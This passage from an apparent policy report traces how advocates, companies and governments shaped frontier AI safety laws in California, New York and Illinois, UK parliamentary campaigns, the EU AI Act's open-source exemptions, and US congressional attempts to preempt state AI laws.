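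Still, nobody has shown that a particular lobbyist wrote or requested Hochul's draft. Lapowsky's sources said the draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked. One guessed that the super PAC had "scared her", because it had just launched an advertisement attacking Bores, a candidate for Congress. She may also have seen California's text as the safest choice, since the largest companies already had to follow it. She objected in her approval message that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

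### Illinois passed its law with little resistance

Illinois's SB 315 passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, but the audits stayed in the bill.

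Most of the narrowing happened before Illinois legislators began, because they started from the California and New York laws. The audits are also limited. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety plan, even if the plan is bad. The state disclosure and whistleblower rules begin in 2027, and the safety plans and audits in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

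OpenAI had a practical reason to support the bill. Its representative told senators that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". Once a company has to follow one such law, a similar one adds little burden and makes a very different one less likely. That may explain why OpenAI accepted the audits, although events in 2026 had also made the danger less hypothetical. The bill's House sponsor mentioned an attack on a municipal water utility in which the attackers used AI.

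### What the campaigners added

Californians supported both SB 1047 and SB 53 by wide margins, and Encode and its allies pushed hard for both bills, but only SB 53 became law. Public support and advocacy weren't enough to get SB 1047 enacted, so they can't explain why SB 53 succeeded, though either may have been necessary.

The bill's scope, the expert report and the developers' acceptance all changed between the two decisions, so it's impossible to tell from California alone which mattered most. New York and Illinois provide a little more evidence. Neither state's law followed a governor's expert report, although both borrowed text from California's law, which had. New York's legislature passed a strong bill over the industry's objections, as California's had in 2024, and neither governor accepted the bill as written. Illinois kept a duty that Wiener had given up, and two leading developers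 still supported the bill.

The bills most likely became law because they were narrowed enough for large developers to accept, which gave the governors little reason to refuse to sign. The effects of the narrowing and of the companies' acceptance are hard to separate, since companies accepted the bills partly because they were narrow.

Public support was already broad, and campaigners don't seem to have created it. In California they helped keep the issue alive by returning with Wiener after a veto that could have ended the effort. Newsom had commissioned a report on regulation, so he might well have signed some transparency law without them, but someone still had to write it and get it through both houses. In New York, legislators won modest improvements by refusing to accept a straight copy of California's law, and supporters' letters may have encouraged them to hold out. The case for mass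 pressure is weakest in Illinois. Advocates helped draft the bill, but it had almost no opponents, and there is little sign that it needed a public campaign to pass.

Advocates can also make a disclosure law more effective once it is in force. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI defended its assessment by citing its tests and the judgement of its internal experts. Calvin read OpenAI's safety plan and disagreed. Outsiders could challenge OpenAI's conduct in this way only because the company had published a plan to compare it with.

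### Britain's signatures without a law

British campaigners have won over many more legislators than ministers. ControlAI, a group that wants to stop companies building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), began approaching parliamentarians in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split about evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest belonged to the devolved legislatures. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza). Members of a community that collaborates with ControlAI wrote it, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

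ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and the group estimates that these directly produced five to ten signatures, or at most one per 1,000 emails. Nearly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a briefing, and about three staff gave these briefings. The emails may have made some politicians more willing to meet, but most of the persuasion seems to have happened in the meetings.

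PauseAI, a protest group that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful models, has also asked its British supporters to write to their representatives. In August 2025 it published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge. The letter put pressure on the company but did not propose a law.

The campaign for legislation became more ambitious in September 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, and three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused. Sobel had used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, but bills introduced this way rarely get far without the government's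 help. In the same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill with a new system of statutory oversight, according to *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (The News International, 2026).

Ministers were not persuaded. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), a lawyer says Narayan was overstating the law. Developers can be sued for copying unlicensed material, but no law forbids training a frontier language model.

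Burnham wants to work with other countries first. At Labour's 2026 conference, he promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to put AI "centre stage" and then to develop a "new global code", Breese reports. ControlAI had also asked for an international agreement, but Burnham's government refused to support the ban.

A Californian senator can take a bill to the governor over the industry's objections, but in Britain the government controls most of Parliament's time. The companies had far more access to ministers than ControlAI did. Official records show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with AI companies and their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. However, many of those meetings probably had nothing to do with safety legislation, and ControlAI was concentrating on backbenchers.

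Mass letter-writing has helped produce a British law before. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began a campaign in which about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs asking for a binding climate law. Eighteen months later a bill was on the government's agenda, and it became the Climate Change Act in 2008. But most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and more than 100 organisations backed the campaign. Far fewer people wrote to MPs as part of ControlAI's campaign, and its issue was new to most MPs.

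### What the mass petitions led to

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no government imposed a pause. In October 2025 the institute gathered more than 100,000 signatures for a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

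Two bills have since proposed something similar: Sobel's, and one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. The second bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

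The statement may have helped make a ban respectable enough to propose, but there is no direct evidence that it led to either bill. Both appeared about 11 months later, when politicians had more recent reasons to act. Breese attributes the growing pressure in Britain partly to an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and to reports of AI agents attacking government systems.

A petition on the UK Parliament's website asked the government to help prevent a race to superintelligence. In June 2026 it had 63 signatures, about half the number of politicians who had signed ControlAI's statement. It needed 10,000 to get a government response.

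The use of a much shorter text from 2023 is easier to trace. The Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence statement, signed by several hundred AI experts and company leaders, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Assembly committee's staff cited it in their analysis of SB 53 as evidence that experts took the loss of control over AI seriously, and ControlAI paraphrased it at the start of its own statement to British politicians. It was useful to them because of who had signed it, including the heads of companies the laws would regulate.

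## How open-source developers changed the EU AI Act

Unlike the opponents of SB 1047, who wanted to stop the bill, most of the open-source developers who spoke up about the EU AI Act accepted that there would be a law and tried to change what it required of them. The final Act requires even less of most open-weight models than the developers' best-known proposal would have, which is a reason to suspect that others were also asking for lighter requirements.

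### The debate of 2022

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated risky uses of AI, such as hiring, but not the models themselves. Open Future, a think tank that promotes open licensing, points out in *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems* that the proposal treated open and closed models alike, regulating neither until it became part of a high-risk system.

In May 2022, France held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU and drafted rules for general-purpose AI systems, which can do many different tasks. The draft covered systems on the market "including in the form of open source software", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

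In *The EU’s attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argued that two exemptions in the draft AI Act would not help open-source developers. One covered models used only in research, but open-source developers want people to use what they build. The other covered developers who banned misuse and prevented it, which is impossible once strangers have their own copies of a model. If a product built on an open model caused a disaster, the company selling it might sue the volunteers who made the model. Engler wanted the law to apply only when someone put a model to a high-risk use. Brookings discloses that Google is a donor, although Engler argued that open models were a check on companies like Google.

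Engler's article started a debate on Twitter, which surprised him. Emily Bender, a linguist, replied that only the people who collect training data can document it properly, and that open-source developers shouldn't have "free rein", according to VentureBeat's *EU AI Act’s possible open source regulation sparks Twitter debate*. News outlets and open-source organisations took up Engler's argument. It spread much as the early criticism of SOPA had, but no platform like Wikipedia or Google brought it to a wider public.

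Two official texts followed. In September, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed excluding open-source systems until someone charged for them or used them for a high-risk purpose. The proposal was close to Engler's request, but it came less than three weeks after his article, so the committee had probably started drafting before reading it.

The Council had more time to respond but gave developers much less. Its December 2022 text still covered open-source general-purpose systems. Open Future found exceptions for research, small companies and providers that ruled out high-risk uses, but none for open source as such. By then, industry had begun to use the developers' argument. The employers' federation BusinessEurope warned in a statement opposing any regulation of general-purpose AI that the "knock-on effect on open source is unknown".

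### The joint paper of 2023

Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The text exempted open-source components of AI systems but not "foundation models", Parliament's name for general-purpose models. The explanatory recitals favoured open source, but a binding article removed the exemption that mattered most to people who publish models.

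On 26 July, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future responded with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They identified the duties in Parliament's text that a volunteer project could not carry out. A quality management system needs dedicated staff who know the law. Projects that borrow computing time can't measure the energy a model uses, because only the owner of the computers can. Developers would also have to keep documents for ten years, but EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal existence, so it was unclear who would have kept them.

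The table compares the paper's five requests with Parliament's text and the final Act. The entries on recitals draw on Chun and colleagues and on the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

| Request | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | No definition | A recital lists software, data, models, tools, services and processes |
| No duties for building open components together or posting them publicly | Recitals agree, but an article excludes foundation models | A recital says that posting to an open repository is not in itself "monetisation"; open models get a partial exemption |
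| Keep the proposed AI Office and let open-source developers take part | Proposes the office | The Commission gets an AI Office |
| Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions | Research exemption excludes such testing | Still excludes it |
| Basic duties for all foundation models, further ones only for commercial or very large ones | One set of duties for all | Basic duties for most, further ones above 10²⁵ training operations |

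The last request was the most important, and the signatories largely got it. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) called the result "very similar to what we had proposed". But stricter duties for more powerful models had other supporters. The Spanish presidency of the Council was making progress with a version that autumn, before France and Germany objected. The paper may have helped to get the idea considered, but no published draft or email shows that negotiators took the idea from it.

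### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral began work in Paris in April 2023. Just over two months later, its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department, although the company had only 22 employees, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs. As minister in 2022, O had said "we need more regulation", but in 2023 he helped launch an open letter in which 150 companies claimed that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

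The German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with the chancellor, ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The watchdog LobbyControl obtained some of the company's lobbying papers. In them, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the models themselves.

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint document making the same argument. They wrote that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". TechInformed reports that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding rules on foundation models, with developers publishing short descriptions of their models. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributes this reversal to pressure from the countries' own AI companies.

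The shared wording is only weak evidence that Aleph Alpha supplied it, because the Commission had started from the same principle in 2021, and Engler and BusinessEurope had both defended it since. A remark by Stanislas Polu, who founded the French start-up Dust, is more direct evidence of influence. After he and Mistral's representatives had dinner with President Macron, Polu wrote on Twitter that he had said something one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next. Polu may have overstated his influence, but few lobbyists describe theirs so openly.

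The three governments could credibly threaten to block the law. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. These three have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more country. The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. No one had to cast a blocking vote, so this could be an example of the unexecuted threat in Wolton's model.

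Even so, the three governments lost on their main demand when the December 2023 deal imposed binding duties on general-purpose models. The companies still seem to have been content with the deal. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder said that a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line".

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) uses internal documents to describe how American companies also lobbied against rules on foundation models. When Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral two months after the deal on the Act, Green members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The investment doesn't show that it was, and Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules.

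### Who is exempt, and from what

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties. For a model to qualify, the European Commission's *Article 53* requires its developer to release it under a licence "that allows for the access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model" and to publish its weights and information on its architecture and use.

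The exemption is based on the assumption that an open release already gives people most of the information the documents would. The exemption doesn't cover the training-data summary or the copyright policy because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, publishing a model "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set".

Under the same article, this exception "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." The Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold has such risks. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or tampering. Under Recital 104, openness is not a sufficient reason to drop those duties. That makes sense, because making a model downloadable lets anyone inspect it but does not test its safety.

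Complete open-source AI systems, such as a chatbot with its interface, have a separate exemption. The December 2023 compromise exempted them from the Act unless they were high-risk, did something the Act prohibits, or fell under the transparency rules for chatbots and generated content.

For models below the threshold, this is more generous than the joint paper's position. The six organisations had accepted technical documentation and risk assessment as basic duties for every foundation model on the market. Paul Keller of Open Future, one of the signatories, complained that open models could now be less well documented than closed ones. He thought companies might adopt open licences just to avoid the paperwork.

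Somebody therefore wanted more for open models than these developers had requested, probably the French government and Mistral. Macron openly lobbied on Mistral's behalf, and Castro (2024) reports in *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* that open source remained in dispute until the final hours, partly because many of Europe's more successful AI start-ups had released open models. Some members of Parliament had also favoured a broad exemption since 2022, so the French may have found Parliament easier to persuade.

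### Whether this was a mobilisation

The campaign was expert lobbying conducted in public and had little in common with connective action. Six organisations agreed on a text and sent it to negotiators, and there is no sign that they asked their users to write to anyone.

The experts had some claim to speak for a community. EleutherAI grew out of a volunteer project, and the joint paper reports that of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, nine belonged to individuals and only two to large technology companies. But GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and *AI Policy @🤗: Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act* describes Hugging Face as a "community-driven company". Both host other people's models, so they had a commercial interest in the request about public repositories. Their users did not vote on the joint paper, though most would presumably have agreed with it.

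National governments and companies probably mattered more to the final exemption. France is the clearest example. In May 2022, while France held the Council presidency, its officials drafted the text that brought open-source models under the law. In late 2023, the French president was lobbying to get them out. The arguments about volunteers and liability had been available for most of that time, but France had since gained an AI company, Mistral. The comparison is imperfect, because ChatGPT had also appeared and a Council presidency is supposed to write compromises that other countries can accept, whatever its own government thinks. Still, the developers' arguments had much more success once a large country had a company that stood to benefit from them.

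The organisations' own contribution is easier to see in the details. A minister who wants to help a national champion may not know why a ten-year record-keeping duty is unworkable for volunteers. The joint paper set out for negotiators which duties to keep as well as which to drop.

### The code of practice

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, a voluntary set of rules that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, joined the drafting process after applying in August 2024.

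The early drafts required developers to have an acceptable use policy and to prohibit certain uses of their models. This contradicts the usual definition of open source, which forbids restrictions on what people use software for. The Open Source Initiative says in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* that it complained about the first draft and saw no improvement in the second. It and like-minded organisations then wrote to the chairs of the drafting groups. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, made the policies optional and exempted open-source AI from having to prohibit certain uses.

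No other change to the Act's open-source rules matches a request so closely. The organisation is describing its own success, and the drafters had another reason to give way, because the Act exempts only models whose licence allows "usage" and following the code would have meant restricting it. But the drafters had left this conflict in place for two drafts, so somebody probably had to keep pointing it out, and a letter from a few specialists was enough to do that.

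Larger companies sought more extensive changes. In a report summarised in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused mainly American firms of pressing the Commission to weaken the code and found that these firms had "structural advantages from early on in the process".

### The digital omnibus

The next changes mostly concerned other parts of the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. That November the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus on AI", a package of amendments it presented as simplification.

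| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The companies therefore got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but none for general-purpose models. The omnibus also stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery and left the Commission to add AI requirements to the separate machinery rules.

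Officials had a practical reason for the delay. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Only one standard had come out by October 2026, when the Parliament's researchers updated the timeline. The companies' letter may have made the Commission readier to act, but the missing standards would have been hard to ignore without it. Some critics of the Act wanted much bigger changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act overregulation and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

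Open-source developers had little reason to organise. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to their exemption in Article 53.

The part of the omnibus that ordinary people were most likely to notice made the Act stricter by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament put the ban on "nudifier" apps in the headline when it announced its final vote on 16 June 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) shows. The package passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Deepfakes have identifiable victims, but a job applicant rejected by a badly tested program in 2027 may never find out that the original timetable would have required checks on that program.

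## Who stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws

One act of Congress could override the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Industry-backed groups have made such an act their main demand, most visibly in Build American AI's advertisements for a "national standard". Supporters of preemption made five serious attempts in 2025 and 2026, but none had produced an act of Congress by early December 2026.

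| Attempt | How it would override state laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | A ten-year ban, later a condition on federal money | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, November to December 2025 | A ban on enforcing state AI laws | Republican leaders left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and loss of broadband money | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
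| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year override of laws on developing models | Sponsors introduced a narrower bill instead |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Override of new state duties on catastrophic risk | Not passed; one sponsor wants to let stronger state laws stand |

### A ten-year ban tied to broadband money

The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2024. A year later House Republicans put one into President Trump's 940-page tax and spending bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it, and threatened to vote against it if it came back from the Senate unchanged. Opposition grew mainly after the House vote, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

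A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* describes a version in which states could apply for a share of $500 million to deploy AI. Any state that took the money would have to go ten years without enforcing the AI restrictions specified in the bill, an arrangement the committee called "voluntary".

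Divided equally, $500 million is $10 million per state, which California could easily have turned down. But opponents argued that the wording also put at risk the $42 billion Congress had already set aside for broadband, an average of $840 million per state. If so, states would have found the condition much harder to refuse. The argument also turned a dispute about AI into one about rural internet access. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the link to broadband backfired on Cruz. However, the Senate parliamentarian advised that the provision did not break the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

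Many state officials wrote to oppose the moratorium, defending their own powers. They included 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and 40 state attorneys general according to Inside Privacy, or 37 according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that more than 260 state legislators called the moratorium "reckless". Demand Progress, which had also fought SOPA, organised more than 140 civil society groups, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

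Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes her warning that companies would get "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

On the other side were the investor Marc Andreessen, the founders of two defence technology companies and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

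### How the compromise collapsed

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic. She worried that it would block her state's ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to imitate musicians' voices without their consent. On Sunday 29 June 2025, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and artists. Critics quickly pointed out that states still could not enforce the exempted laws if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

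On Monday morning the moratorium looked likely to pass. The editor of Transformer had reacted to the deal by suggesting that the AI safety movement kept losing every major policy fight, as he recalled ruefully in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

According to Nguyen, Mike Davis then rang Steve Bannon, the right-wing host of the *War Room* show, at 8 am. Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs a group called the Article III Project, said the compromise was worse than the original and asked for the show's first hour. The two men and their guests urged viewers to phone their senators about what they called "AI amnesty". Bannon then spoke to Blackburn and promised that his audience would support her if she abandoned the deal.

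At about 6 pm Bannon announced on air that she had. Blackburn confirmed it at 8 pm and an hour later filed an amendment with Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the whole provision. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, then signed on.

Cruz's best remaining hope was a public endorsement from Trump, which might have won back Republicans. According to Cruz, Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and lobbyists expected him to endorse it at 1 am. But Davis had been pressing Trump's staff to keep him out of it, and says in Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* that he also texted Trump directly. Trump made no endorsement, and shortly after 4 am on Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment, with Cruz voting for it.

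### Why 99 to 1 says little about how close it was

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 members who voted with the Democrats. An amendment fails on a tie, so the moratorium's opponents needed four Republicans. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were already against it. Blackburn and Collins joined them, for a total of 51 votes. If Blackburn had kept to the deal and nobody else had changed position, the vote would have been 50 to 50 and the moratorium would have stayed in the bill.

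The other 49 Republicans then had no reason to defend the moratorium. A senator who voted to keep a provision that was certain to lose would have annoyed the governors, the parents and Bannon's audience without saving it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that Cruz admitted many senators would rather have avoided the vote. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against the amendment, but he may not have supported the moratorium. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that Tillis was opposing every amendment on principle.

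Senators later found the tally useful as proof of overwhelming opposition to preemption, but it mostly measures how quickly politicians leave a losing side.

### Calls, governors or procedure

Davis told Nguyen that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators." This seems to be the only published count of the calls, and it comes from the man who organised them. Spread over 53 Republican offices, 9,000 contacts is about 170 each. An ordinary congressional office was getting 200 to 300 a working day in 2013, so the calls would have been noticeable but hardly overwhelming. Davis says they continued "all day and all night", and those after 6 pm were too late to change Blackburn's mind.

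Bannon's conversation with Blackburn may have mattered more than the calls, because he could offer her the support of an audience she would need again. Republican staffers and conservative lobbyists gave him and Davis all the credit, as did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, even though his own organisation had an interest in claiming some. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her, and she blamed "problems with the language". She could have reached that view by listening to the groups that had spotted the loophole.

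In her statement that night, she warned that Big Tech could "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Davis later made the same three complaints to Nguyen, but he may have been repeating hers.

State officials had been sending letters against the moratorium for weeks, and it still had the votes on Monday morning. The letters weren't enough alone, but they made it much safer for Republicans in Congress to oppose a provision their leaders wanted, because those members could say they were siding with Republican governors.

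Senate procedure let Republicans try to pass the ban without Democratic votes, but it also let any senator force a vote on removing it, so leaders could not protect the deal by keeping Blackburn's amendment off the floor. They also had little room to punish anyone, because they needed nearly every vote to pass the budget bill. MeriTalk reports that the bill passed later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

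This episode is better evidence of a campaign's influence than anything in the SB 1047 case. The decisive senator had publicly agreed to one position, a campaign targeted her, and she reversed herself within about a day, though she might have done so anyway. But it is poor evidence for the influence of leaderless online networks, because the campaign depended on a broadcaster with a large audience and a lawyer who could text the president.

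Catastrophic risk also played little part in the argument. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law yet, and both might have been blocked in practice if their states had accepted the federal money. Country musicians and grieving parents did much to prevent that.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, confirmed that Republican leaders were trying to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. This time Trump publicly supported the idea, posting that "we MUST have one Federal Standard". UnHerd (2025) lists Bannon, Hawley, Paul and the governors of California, Florida and Arkansas among the opponents.

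Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill". His opposition mattered more than it had in the summer, because a defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, more than Republicans had. Some Republicans also objected. Within weeks Scalise was "looking at other places" to put the ban, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. There was no vote, and nobody seems to have published a count of calls to Congress.

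Trump loudly demanded preemption in November and still didn't get it. This suggests that his silence in July was not the only reason the moratorium failed, although the bill he wanted to use in November was harder to pass.

On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds, which revived Cruz's funding condition without going through Congress. Senators had no amendment to vote on, so opponents could not repeat July's campaign. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers that dispute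 through the year. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a conflicting state law, and EPIC argued that the agency had no power to do that either.

The order discouraged some states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers' decision to hold back. But the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to identify the state laws it considered onerous, and the number of state bills kept rising. New York and Illinois enacted their safety laws after the order.

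Colorado's case is harder to interpret. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 law on AI discrimination, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one. The lawsuits may have hurried legislators along, but Fortune (2026) reports that the state's own Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had been pressing them to weaken the law.

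### Offering a federal law in return

The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In 2026, supporters of preemption began to offer something in exchange.

The White House acted first, asking Congress in a March framework to stop states from regulating AI development. States could keep generally applicable child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This exemption would have met some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. Technology companies praised the framework, but Congress did not act on it.

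In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety plans, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

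Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group led by Brad Carson, had already started advertising in Massachusetts to urge Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The draft alarmed state legislators, and the consumer group Public Citizen called it "disastrous". Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

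Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. The advertisements may have influenced Trahan, but she and Obernolte had published a draft to collect objections, so they would probably have changed it anyway.

The new bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep laws protecting minors, laws that apply to everyone and rules for businesses that use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets.

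The narrowing therefore helped nearly everyone in the 2025 coalition except the AI safety groups. A parent or governor who had fought the moratorium to save a chatbot law could keep that law under the FRONTIER Act, so they would have less reason to make calls in support of SB 53.

But the bill would give those groups some things the states haven't. The largest developers would need a federally licensed organisation to keep assessing whether their safeguards were adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audits. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

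On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which a state law that protected people more than the federal one would survive, as a state's higher minimum wage does. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats had by then won both chambers of Congress and would take control in January. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

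### The argument for one national standard

A company trains a model once and offers it in every state. If California regulates the training, its rules also affect Texans, who can't vote in California. The Senate Commerce Committee argued in 2025 that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country. Each state could also demand a different test of the same model. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws and nearly 1,000 pending bills in July 2025. Large companies can afford lawyers to track them more easily than small ones can.

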